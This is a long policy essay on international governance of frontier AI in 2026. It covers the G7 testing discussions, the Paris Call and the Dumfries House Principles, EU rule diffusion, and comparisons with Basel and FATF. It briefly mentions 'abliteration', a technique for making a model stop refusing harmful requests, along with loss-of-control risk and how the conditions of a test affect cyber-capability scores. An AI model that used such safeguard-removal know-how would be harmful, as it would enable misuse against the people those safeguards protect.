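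Supporters can point to some improvement since June. Hassabis called the order "a bit of a wake-up call", and the administration later developed a voluntary process for reviewing new models. In September Altman called the review of OpenAI's Astra model "productive", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), though he was speaking in an interview with the commerce secretary, where he was unlikely to complain. The request that same month to keep new models from British testers until Americans had examined them shows that a more orderly process at home does not guarantee better treatment for allies.

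A more persuasive defence is that allies already depend on Washington. Staying out of a coalition would not give Canada or Germany any more protection from a sudden order, and joining might at least give them a regular place to object. This is a good reason to negotiate, especially for countries that have something the Americans need, but Washington may still prove unreliable.

### Who gains from the standards

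Washington has had some success attracting members to its own AI coalition, Pax Silica. Ten partners joined in June 2026, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan, which brought the total to 24. The United States and 34 other nations also signed a joint statement in favour of AI-led growth. The State Department is offering money through three planned agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million. The first project is a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities to speed up shipments of chips and minerals.

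Countries will join an American-led group when membership requires little of them. Pax Silica's founding declaration is not binding, and signing it does not oblige a country to accept foreign safety rules or to stop trading with China. The group also includes Kazakhstan, which is not a democracy. This suggests that Washington cares more about minerals and supply routes than about how a partner is governed, so a US-led coalition may not be a coalition of democracies.

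Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI objected to American leadership on standards. He told POLITICO after the lunch that "owning the standards and enforcing them" was the way to become "unassailable" in foreign markets, and summed up the American pitch as "Trust us—we'll set standards here, and then we'll export them to you."

The risk is real because choices about testing affect companies differently. A standard might require developers to monitor every user's requests for signs of misuse. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do that, but one that lets customers download the weights, as Mistral often does, cannot. The standard would favour American developers of closed models even if its only purpose were safety. Tests that require a large staff would have a similar effect. *Behind the Curtain* notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already have the lawyers and security teams for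 a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would have a much harder time.

Mensch also has an interest, since Mistral competes with the companies that would help write the standards. Some of the plans include partial protections. Hassabis, for example, would exempt models below the frontier and put independent experts and open-source representatives on the board. These measures address the worry about small firms better than the worry about American control, because neither gives a foreign company or government a vote.

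Wheeler thinks the companies want common rules mainly because different national rules would break up a large and profitable market. Amodei asked the leaders at Evian to "resist the temptation to splinter".

Commercial interest could explain some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Mandatory tests and a government veto would cost Anthropic money and could keep its products off the market. Controls on chips and distillation would fall mainly on Chinese competitors that offer free alternatives to the models Anthropic sells. Anthropic's interest in those controls does not make its argument for them wrong, but governments should ask for more independent evidence on them because they are where the company has the most to gain.

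Wheeler would accept the executives' offer if governments and civil society took part in writing the standards and the standards were enforceable. The proposed rules would cover technical safety and how companies behave in the market, including whether rivals can get the computing power they need. One of Wheeler's examples is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Countries that ignore its standards risk a blacklist that makes banking harder. Another is the Basel Committee on banking rules, which central bankers from a slightly larger group of countries founded in 1974. Wheeler mistakenly credits G7 leaders with creating it after 2008, but the comparison still works because national regulators enforce the committee's rules.

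These remedies would make the standards fairer but would not remove the advantage that Mensch described. American developers would know the most about the models being tested, and they or agencies that work with them would probably write the first drafts.

### European arguments for independence

If the rules and the models both come from the United States, Europeans have a reason to build models of their own. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told the Associated Press that the order against Anthropic showed how countries "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lose access to advanced AI. The European Commission had responded to the same worry before the order, when it presented a package of measures on technological sovereignty earlier in June that included plans to strengthen European AI.

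The most ambitious form of independence is a European or multinational frontier model. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), from the University of Oxford, argues that mid-sized economies could produce competitive frontier models within a few years if they pooled their existing, planned and readily available computing power. But it adds that keeping up afterwards would probably take significantly more investment.

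The UN panel's figures show how difficult this would be. If the United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, all other countries together have about 10%. That might be enough for one strong model, because several competing developers divide the American share. But governments would have to agree on who hosts the machines, who pays and who gets to use the result, and persuade their own companies to give up capacity.

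A more modest aim is to have a substitute good enough to keep essential services running after a cut-off, which would not require European companies to match the best American model. Kimi K3 and similar models already offer one, since no government can switch off a copy that a hospital runs on its own computers. Relying on them would make Europe less dependent on Washington, but Europe would have to wait for Chinese companies to publish the next version, which neither Brussels nor Washington wants.

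Independence also carries safety risks. A European frontier model would add another competitor to the race that Hassabis describes and another set of weights for thieves to steal. But a credible model of their own would give Europeans more influence over shared standards. For most of them, that influence is probably a better reason to invest than the hope of doing without American AI altogether.

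### What governments have said

Canada came closest to backing American leadership, but the evidence comes only from anonymous sources, who told CNBC that Carney agreed the United States could play a lead role in setting AI standards. Carney declined to comment publicly. Constantin's headline that "Canada said yes" to the coalition overstates the evidence, because a country can accept American leadership on standards without agreeing to exclude China.

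An OpenAI official told Semafor that Carney had compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation and which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20, a larger group of major economies, created the board, whose members include China. The comparison therefore suggests a wider membership than Amodei proposed.

In public, Carney stressed independence. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that he thought the order against Anthropic showed a need to "build out and diversify". In a speech in Dublin, he said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". Earlier that month, Canada had announced a plan to help middle powers (influential states other than the United States and China) develop an alternative to the big AI companies.

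Macron supported cooperation among democracies and wanted to keep frontier models from authoritarian regimes, so France shared part of Amodei's aim. He welcomed Washington's recognition that the models could be dangerous but called the American order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

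The European Commission was milder in tone. Von der Leyen said that Europe and the United States had "shared security interests and a common responsibility to lead", committing the EU to working with Washington, but as a joint leader. The EU already has an AI law that requires developers to test their models, so it would enter a coalition with its own rules to defend.

The US government did not publicly adopt the executives' plan. Trump and senior officials discussed an American-led effort on standards at the lunch, according to Axios, and Trump said afterwards, "we're leading China". At a United Nations meeting in Geneva three weeks later, White House adviser Katie Strickland spoke about adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. The administration clearly wants American leadership in AI, but it has shown much less interest in the binding tests that Amodei considers part of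 the deal.

China had rejected the general idea long before Evian. In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023, the Chinese government opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. It offers its own organisation as an alternative. In July, Kahn (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* that President Xi Jinping had signalled continued support for open-source AI. Supporting open-source AI suits China's interests because free models win foreign users whom American companies would otherwise charge. It also appeals to governments that were paying for a model Washington has just turned off.

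## From summit talk to testing standards

At the Evian lunch, Altman asked for globally accepted testing standards, and Macron announced a platform for democracies to set them. The G7's digital ministers had discussed the subject 19 days earlier, on 29 May 2026, and returned to it in October. By then they had named the main dangers and the companies that should deal with them, but had not told those companies which test result should stop a release.

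### What the ministers agreed in May

The "Promoting Secure AI" section of the G7 (2026) *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* begins with two kinds of risk. AI systems can have design flaws or security weaknesses, and malicious people can misuse them, for example in cyber attacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. The ministers wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to both.

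They made one promise about testing. During France's presidency, they would start discussions with the OECD, members of an international network of government testing institutes, and others to make different ways of assessing AI risks easier to understand and compare. A single meeting would be enough to keep that promise. The aim itself is also modest, because two countries could achieve it while keeping entirely different tests, as long as their officials could explain how the results relate.

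In their May declaration, the ministers also replaced "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, the usual phrase in Hiroshima documents, with "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI. The declaration gives no reason for the change, but it may reflect an American preference, since the Trump administration had dropped the word "safety" from the name of its own testing centre in 2025.

The ministers offered more practical measures on AI-generated content. National experts are to keep sharing detection methods, and France has contributed an open-source tool that runs several detectors on the same item so users can compare the results.

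### The chair's statement of October

The ministers met again online on 20 October. France's minister for AI and digital affairs chaired the meeting, and the United States took part. Five invited countries joined only for a separate item on child safety. The text on AI security is a chair's statement, which is the presidency's own account of the discussion. It commits the other members to less than a declaration that they had all negotiated and adopted would.

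The fullest account is Akinai's *G7 digital ministers issue chair's statement on frontier AI safety* (2026), an article in the Japanese newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun based on the communications ministry's provisional translation. The chair again divides the risks into two groups. The description of misuse is much the same as in May, but the other group now includes unintended behaviour that could lead to "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The ministers had not mentioned this danger in May's section on secure AI. Warnings about it had since become much more prominent. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) described global alarm in September over the risks AI poses to humans.

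The ministers discussed measures that developers could take to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage of a model's life. The chair specifies that this includes the time before a model goes on the market, but does not make any of the measures a requirement.

The chair sees a need for G7 members to coordinate how they recognise incidents and share information about them. A working system would require much more detail. If a French hospital found that someone had used an American model to break into its records, officials would need to know whether this counted as a reportable incident, whether the hospital or the developer should report it, how quickly, and whether France could pass the details to Canada.

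### Four channels and a possible high-level group

AI security is spread across four existing G7 groups, which the chair lists in a footnote:

- The Digital and Technology Working Group supports the digital ministers.
- The Cybersecurity Working Group brings together national cybersecurity agencies.
- The Cyber Expert Group consists of cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities.
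- The Ise-Shima Cyber Group belongs to the foreign ministers' side of the G7.

The national cybersecurity agencies have produced the most specific document of the four. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum elements of a "software bill of materials" for AI in May, and reported later that month that Germany and Italy had negotiated them. A software bill of materials lists the components inside a product, so when someone discovers a flaw in one component, a company can quickly check whether its own systems contain it. The G7 can therefore agree on technical detail, but this was an easier subject than testing, because countries can agree on what belongs in the list without agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

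The financial experts in the Cyber Expert Group have been more general. Their October 2025 statement on AI encourages countries to monitor developments, promote collaboration between the public sector, companies and universities, and address new cyber risks (HM Treasury, 2025). The leaders gave the group further work at Evian.

A serious incident could involve all four groups at once. If a new model could find flaws in payment software used by thousands of banks, the financial experts would know which banks were exposed, the cybersecurity agencies could help fix the flaws, the digital ministries would probably be in touch with the developer, and diplomats might have to deal with the developer's home government.

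Members considered creating a dedicated high-level group for such cases, to coordinate the various parts of the G7. The chair mentions it as one of several possibilities, and the ministers did not create it. Macron had said in June that ministers would finish work on the platform for common standards in September. The group considered in October was a more limited idea, because it would mainly help existing groups work together and would not necessarily write tests.

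Akinai argues that relying on existing bodies suits Japan because the Hiroshima process remains a foundation for the G7's work. A new organisation would have set off a contest over its design and leadership. Existing bodies are also quicker to use because they already have staff and members. But governments set them up for other purposes, not to decide whether a frontier model is safe enough to release.

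### What each outside body can contribute

The chair suggests drawing on the work of national institutes and several international bodies, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts.

The body closest to testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments launched in 2024 under another name. Its members, including the American, British, Canadian, French and Japanese institutes, can compare methods, run the same test in several countries and find out why their results differ. But the network is not a regulator, and its members need access to the models. The White House's September request about the British institute showed how easily that access can be interrupted.

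The OECD provides common formats that make reports easier to compare, but it does not test models itself. It runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, and officials can use its working party on AI governance to agree on definitions. It has also developed a common way of describing AI incidents, which could help the G7 share information.

ISO and IEC are worldwide standards organisations whose members are national bodies. They write AI standards through a joint committee. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor can certify that a company has a proper process for assessing risks without showing that any particular model is safe. A separate standard would have to define a test of the model itself.

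ETSI, a European standards organisation whose members include many companies, has published basic cybersecurity requirements for AI systems. These are mostly about protecting the systems from attackers, rather than whether a model can help someone attack other systems. For example, a developer could protect its model's weights perfectly and still sell access to a model that is very good at hacking banks.

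CEN and CENELEC, which work together, have the closest connection to law. The European Commission has asked them to write standards supporting the EU's AI Act. Once the Commission accepts such a standard, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The original request was mainly about high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, and not about the abilities of frontier models. But it shows how a technical document can acquire legal force. A legislature imposes a general duty, which the G7 cannot do, and a standard then spells out one way to meet it.

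### From "malicious cyber activity" to a threshold

Testing for cyberattack capability before release is a good example of what remains to be done. Both G7 texts mention the danger, and governments already have some experience testing for it. The table shows the steps from the political phrase to a rule that a developer would have to obey.

| Step | In the G7 texts of May and October 2026 | Still missing |
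|---|---|---|
| Name the danger | Malicious cyber activity | Nothing |
| Say who should act, and when | Developers, before and after release | A duty to act |
| Define the ability | No definition | Whether finding a flaw is enough, or the model must break in without help |
| Agree on a test | A suggestion to use existing work | A set of tasks and the conditions for running them |
| Set a threshold | No threshold | A score |
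| Attach a consequence | No consequence | For example delay, stronger safeguards or restricted access |
| Check the result | Voluntary work with independent experts | An outsider with a right to examine the model |
| Enforce the rule | No enforcement | A national law or licence |

The G7 has done little work on the second step and none on the third. The June dispute over Fable 5 shows why a definition matters. American officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether the flaws the model had found were serious enough to count, and an agreed definition would have made clear whether already known flaws did.

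The conditions of a test can change the result as much as the choice of tasks. Suppose a model succeeds at a simulated break-in 5% of the time. In a single attempt it will probably fail. If each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^*k*

With 50 attempts this comes to about 92%. A real attacker can often try again with little effort, so a tester who allows one attempt could easily underestimate the danger. Testers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Testing with them on measures what an ordinary customer can do, while testing with them off is closer to measuring what a thief who had stolen the weights could do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, yet they could get very different scores on the same test because their safeguards differ.

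A usable rule might require extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 20 of 100 simulated break-ins when allowed 50 attempts at each. These numbers are invented, but a developer could test a model against them and could not test it against a phrase such as "malicious cyber activity". A low threshold would keep useful tools from people who defend networks, and a high one would let through models that are more dangerous. Experts can estimate these effects, but choosing the real numbers is also a political decision, because governments would have to decide how much risk to accept.

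Until they do, developers mostly set thresholds for themselves. OpenAI and Google each define their own levels of dangerous capability, so a test result that led one company to hold back a model might not stop another from releasing it. National or EU law can require testing and risk management regardless of what the G7 agrees, but the same model may then face different rules in different places.

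### Canada's proposed board

Canada wanted a new body to evaluate AI models before their release, BNN Bloomberg reported. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, raised the idea of a "technology stability board" with G7 counterparts on 22 September, after discussing AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday. Carney had said a week earlier that a global body along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense.

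The comparison only partly fits Solomon's description. The Financial Stability Board monitors whether its members carry out agreed rules, but national authorities supervise individual banks. An AI board built the same way could recommend a cyber threshold and leave each country to apply it. A board that tested every frontier model itself would need technical staff, secure computers and access to unreleased products. It would probably also need the US government's agreement, because so many of the developers are American.

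Canada's proposal was still under discussion. Solomon announced no draft charter and no state or company signatories, and Akinai's account of the October statement does not mention the board. The high-level group that ministers considered instead might suit governments that want faster coordination without giving an international body a say over releases.

Canada made more practical progress with Britain. On 13 October the two countries renewed an AI security partnership under which their AI institutes will cooperate. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists sharing information on frontier risks, collaborating on technical standards, and "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Two institutes that run the same test and compare results can settle questions of method that are hard to resolve in a meeting of ministers.

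### The Paris Call

On 9 November, Macron hosted a meeting of roughly 50 participants at the Élysée Palace, many of whom joined by video. The meeting produced the *Paris Call for AI Safety and Security* (Élysée, 2026), the most detailed of the international texts that autumn.

French officials seem to have reused some of their G7 work in the Paris Call. In October the chair recorded that the French presidency, rather than the members together, recognised the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global". The same sentence appears in the Paris Call on behalf of everyone who signed. By moving the discussion to a separate declaration, France could go ahead with willing countries without needing all seven G7 members to agree.

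The published lists of signatories differ slightly. The first column below comes from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the second from Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
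| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI, Domyn | The same, except for Sakana AI |
| Civil society and research | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

The United States did not sign. Its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November either. Of the G7 members, Germany and Italy are also missing from both lists, although the German company Black Forest Labs and the Italian company Domyn signed. The declaration remained open to new signatories.

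The signatories made commitments in three areas. On testing, governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by shared technical standards and tools. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold testing methods and results and would help most with agreeing on a test. The signatories pay particular attention to cyber attacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control, a slightly longer list of dangers than in the October statement.

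On responsibility, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. The shutdown promise covers only operations "within their control". This is sensible because a developer cannot switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded, but it leaves a gap for companies that release weights. The signatories separately acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

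Governments want to align how they classify serious AI incidents and to share information in time to respond. They promise only to explore whether a new mechanism would help. They also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees.

Several of the strongest promises depend on decisions nobody has made yet. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but this requires nothing of them on cyber capability where an authority has no standard for it. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and consistently with their existing arrangements, so a company could argue that its current practice is enough. The French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc reported that it set no shared limits on risk.

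The French and Dutch versions of the declaration list verification among the areas that urgently need results. Canada's version omits the word, perhaps because Ottawa posted an earlier draft. Even the versions that include it do not name anyone to do the verifying. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, also found it unclear how the commitments would be enforced, or how well they could work without the United States and China.

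The Paris Call still adds to the October statement. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted public commitments on shutdown mechanisms and disclosure, and researchers can later check whether the repository exists and what companies have put in it. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

### The Dumfries House Principles and the White House deadlines

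Google did sign a British text a few weeks later, a set of ten principles on responsible AI. The principles came out of talks at Dumfries House in Scotland, to which King Charles III had invited AI developers and others in October. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted them. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories.

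The signatories promise AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", remains under human control and respects human dignity. Other principles concern fairness, prudence and the environment. The principles are easier to accept than the Paris commitments because they are less specific. A company can sincerely support human control without agreeing on which cyber test should delay a release. Google's signature therefore does not show that the company would accept an outside evaluator or a common threshold. LaCasse reported that it was unclear whether the principles were binding, and mentioned no plan for checking whether companies follow them.

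In September the US government concluded its own arrangement with developers, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. This may have made the Paris Call less attractive to Washington, though American officials have not given that as their reason for staying out. In early December the White House's AI task force set deadlines for parts of the Joint Commitment. Developers are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with third-party evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027.

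These deadlines make the American commitment easier to check than the Paris Call or the Dumfries House Principles, since a developer will either have an outside evaluator by the end of December or not. But having an evaluator does not settle what it should measure or what result should block a release, and LaCasse found no known penalty for missing a date. The first deadline falls one day before the United States takes over the G7 presidency.

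## How rules made by a few reach everyone else

A country outside the G7 has reason to care who drafts the Hiroshima code, the Paris Call and the other voluntary texts that G7 governments have helped write. It can ignore the texts, but its people use models that foreign companies have already trained, and the companies' choices are built into those models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce such images depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer settles in one place. If the model can produce them, users can generate them wherever it is available.

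The twenty jurisdictions in the study host no frontier developer, and each has to govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". Five of them (Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan) are G7 members, so they at least help draft its texts. Other countries usually see a text only once it is final, and by then it may already be becoming hard to refuse. This can happen when companies adopt it as policy, a large market makes it a condition of access, other governments copy it, or it is written into technical standards.

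### One company policy for the whole world

Training a frontier model is expensive, so developers usually train one and sell it everywhere with the same safeguards. For example, the filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after its dispute with the US Commerce Department applied to users worldwide. It could block a harmless request from a programmer in Nairobi, even though Kenya's government had no part in the discussions between Anthropic and the department.

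Companies' safety policies can have a similar reach. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, counts twelve companies that have published such a policy, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The policies that METR first studied in 2024 all used thresholds for what a model can do. If a model crosses such a threshold and the company delays its release, customers in every country will probably have to wait.

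The G7 deserves little credit for these policies. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, before the Hiroshima code existed, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them. No documented case shows a developer changing a worldwide policy because of the code.

### A market too large to give up

The EU's AI Act covers companies whose AI is used in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and test them for large-scale risks, and the Commission's AI Office can fine developers that don't. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that a company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act.

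The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) distinguishes between companies adopting the EU standard for all their customers and other governments using EU law as a template. Companies adopt the standard globally when they cannot afford to leave the EU market and a separate version for the rest of the world would cost more than it saved. Europe's data protection law met both conditions, and Apple and Google came to apply its standards globally.

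AI may be easier to divide by market. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's (2026) argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give only European customers the full risk documents. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so separate versions would be costly. Both can be right, because they are describing different rules. A company can withhold a document at almost no cost, but it would have to do extra work to remove a safeguard from the version it sells in Kenya. People outside the EU are therefore more likely to get the safety measures than the risk documents.

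*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted that large American companies in particular would extend the EU's rules for high-risk systems beyond Europe. The better documented example so far is Switzerland, which had no vote on the EU's AI Act and has almost no rules of its own on general-purpose AI. An expert who reviewed the Swiss findings for Schwab and colleagues attributed this lack of rules to reliance on the Act's reach abroad.

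*EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how a poorer country might come under the same rules. Guatemalan exporters would comply to keep their European customers, then lobby their government to impose the rules on competitors at home. This prediction is plausible, and compliance could require substantial investment that Guatemala would struggle to afford.

### Copying into law and government purchasing

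Vietnam's AI law, the first comprehensive one in Southeast Asia, took effect on 1 March 2026. *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026) reports that it draws on the EU AI Act, and IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* calls it a clear case of the Brussels effect. *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, finds many similar terms but also many discrepancies, and vague points that the government still has to clarify.

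Other countries have copied even more selectively. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, written before Vietnam passed its law, describes how South Korea borrowed the EU's language of risk and transparency but left out its heavy pre-launch checks. The highest Korean fine is about €21,000, while the EU's can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. In Chile, universities, companies and civil society opposed a bill closely modelled on the EU Act, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Schwab and colleagues also found that no other jurisdiction in their sample had adopted by name the EU's category of general-purpose AI models, the part of the Act that matters most for frontier developers.

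Japan is the best example of a government reusing the Hiroshima texts. Its communications and economy ministries include the Hiroshima guiding principles in their non-binding *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026). Japan's guideline on government purchases of generative AI has more force, because suppliers must pass checks before release and again after a major model update. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". It is less clear how much the purchasing rules draw on the Hiroshima texts. According to the Digital Agency's *Second Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board*, participants in one meeting wanted the government to clarify the link with the Hiroshima reporting framework.

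There is no documented case of a government outside the G7 writing the Hiroshima code into binding law. Within the G7, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) found that members' national rules were highly compatible with the code. This is weak evidence that members copied the code, because negotiators may have written it to fit rules their countries already had or planned.

Lawmakers also copy from companies. According to METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*, California now requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, something several companies had been doing voluntarily for two years. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American state bills close to existing industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. A company that writes its own policy early can therefore influence the law that later competitors must follow.

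### Standards that trade takes for granted

After a body such as ISO publishes a technical standard, customers can write it into contracts and regulators can refer to it. World Trade Organization rules normally require members that regulate a product to start from any relevant international standard, so a government that took no part in drafting a standard may have to justify departing from it. But these rules cover goods, and it is uncertain how far they apply to an AI model used over the internet.

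No such standard exists yet for frontier models. Schwab and colleagues report that even the EU has no harmonised standard for general-purpose models. The nearest example is a definition that the US standards institute took from an ISO and IEC document, which calls an AI system "safe" if it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. Many people now use the institute's framework, but exporters do not lose sales over that definition.

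### Two older cases from finance

Small groups of mostly rich countries have written financial rules for the rest of the world for decades. Wheeler offered two of these groups, the Basel Committee and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), as models for AI. The Basel Committee's rules include how much capital banks must hold against losses. Researchers have studied the effects of both groups.

| | Basel Committee | FATF | Hiroshima code |
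|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Central banks of about a dozen rich countries, 1974 | The G7, the European Commission and eight other countries, 1989 | The G7, 2023 |
| Who applies the rules | National supervisors, to their banks | Governments, to banks and other businesses | Companies, to themselves |
| Pressure on outsiders | Investors, foreign regulators and international lenders | Public lists of countries with weak controls | Little so far |
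| Later widening | China, India, Brazil and other large economies joined in 2009 | About 40 members, plus regional bodies covering most other countries | Other governments can declare support, but the text has not changed |

The Basel banking rules spread far beyond the countries that wrote them. According to *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020), regulators from the largest financial centres designed them in private, for complex banks with trillions of dollars in assets. Non-members had no duty to adopt them. Yet *Mind the gap* (2018) analyses a survey in which 90 of 100 non-member jurisdictions had adopted the second set of rules, Basel II, at least in part, or were doing so, and 81 had taken some step towards adopting Basel III.

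Those numbers make adoption look deeper than it was. Jones and Zeitz, in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, call it shallow and highly selective in most non-member countries, though it increased over time. *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption*, from the Global Economic Governance Programme, covers eleven developing countries and regions. Three had adopted some part of Basel II or III in 2015, and all but Ethiopia had done so by January 2019.

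*Navigating global banking standards* gives two main reasons why countries adopted the standards: politicians wanted to show foreign investors that their country was open, and banks wanted to expand abroad. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had also strongly encouraged non-members to adopt earlier standards. A country can have all these reasons to adopt a rule even if it suits the country's banks badly.

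Researchers have found some signs that the rules suit poor countries badly. Jones warns in *Banking Standards and Low Income Countries* that the capital and liquidity rules may reduce lending in poor countries' priority areas. Roland (2019) reported in *Basel III may fuel US banks' lending decline in Third World* that central bankers from developing countries thought Basel III might have contributed to a fall in lending by global banks. Those banks had other reasons to retreat after the 2008 crisis, so it is hard to be sure of Basel III's effect.

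The Basel Committee admitted China, India and other large emerging economies a year before it published Basel III in 2010, but the rules were not designed for smaller, poorer countries such as Rwanda. In 2019 the Center for Global Development was still asking for more small and less developed countries to take part in the deliberations. Its *Six Recommendations for Making Basel III Work for Emerging Markets* (2024) describes the rules as calibrated mainly for advanced countries.

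The FATF puts more direct pressure on outsiders. Countries that have promised to fix weaknesses go on its "grey list", and those that do not cooperate go on a "black list". Foreign banks may respond to a grey-listing with extra checks or by cutting ties, although the listing itself does not restrict any transaction. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, compared financial flows before and after the FATF published its decisions. They estimate that listing reduces banking and capital inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows came back after a country was removed from the list.

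Estimates from other studies vary. An IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), found a large reduction, averaging 7.6% of GDP according to White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*. Some older studies found little or no consistent effect, but they mostly used annual figures, which can hide a sudden drop. There is fairly good evidence that listing costs poorer countries money, but less evidence about its benefits. Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results do not show whether listing reduces money laundering.

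### Where the comparison with AI fails

When Ghana adopts a Basel rule, its supervisor applies it to Ghanaian banks. If Ghana adopted the Hiroshima code, most of the code's actions would apply to no one in the country, because no frontier developer is based there. A badly designed developer code would therefore do less direct damage to Ghana than a bad banking rule, but Ghana would also have less power to correct the code. Rules for organisations that use AI would be more like banking rules.

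The G7 also has no equivalent of the payment system. A grey-listed country cannot easily do without foreign banks, but a country that dislikes the G7's AI rules can download a capable Chinese model. Washington can use export controls to restrict access to American models, but that power belongs to one government and is not tied to whether a country follows the Hiroshima code.

Finally, a supervisor can check a bank's capital against a numerical requirement, but none of the 127 AI prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found sets a threshold for a model's abilities. The Basel Committee also had 16 years between its first and second accords, while a test for frontier models could be out of date within months. The two finance cases are therefore better evidence of how rules spread, and whom they may fit badly, than of whether the G7 could enforce rules on AI.

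### Should those affected have a say?

Political theorists have a name, the all-affected principle, for the idea that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. It gives a simple argument against the G7:

1. Those affected by a rule should have a say in making it.
2. Rules for frontier AI affect nearly everyone.
3. A club of seven states therefore lacks the standing to make them alone.

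The second claim is hard to deny when one model serves users in most countries. The first is harder to defend, because an American interest rate decision affects borrowers all over the world, yet few people think all those borrowers should vote on it. Some theorists therefore prefer a narrower principle, that only those whom a rule binds are entitled to a say in it. By that standard, a voluntary code wrongs nobody, because a country or company can decline it.

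The way rules spread weakens this defence, more in some cases than in others. Vietnam's National Assembly chose to borrow from the EU and changed what it borrowed, so Vietnam's own institutions had a say, while the programmer in Nairobi had none. A grey-listed country is formally free to ignore the FATF, but the consequences of doing so make its consent doubtful. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) makes a related point about the Brussels effect: when companies comply because they need a market, their compliance does not show that the rule-maker has rightful authority over them.

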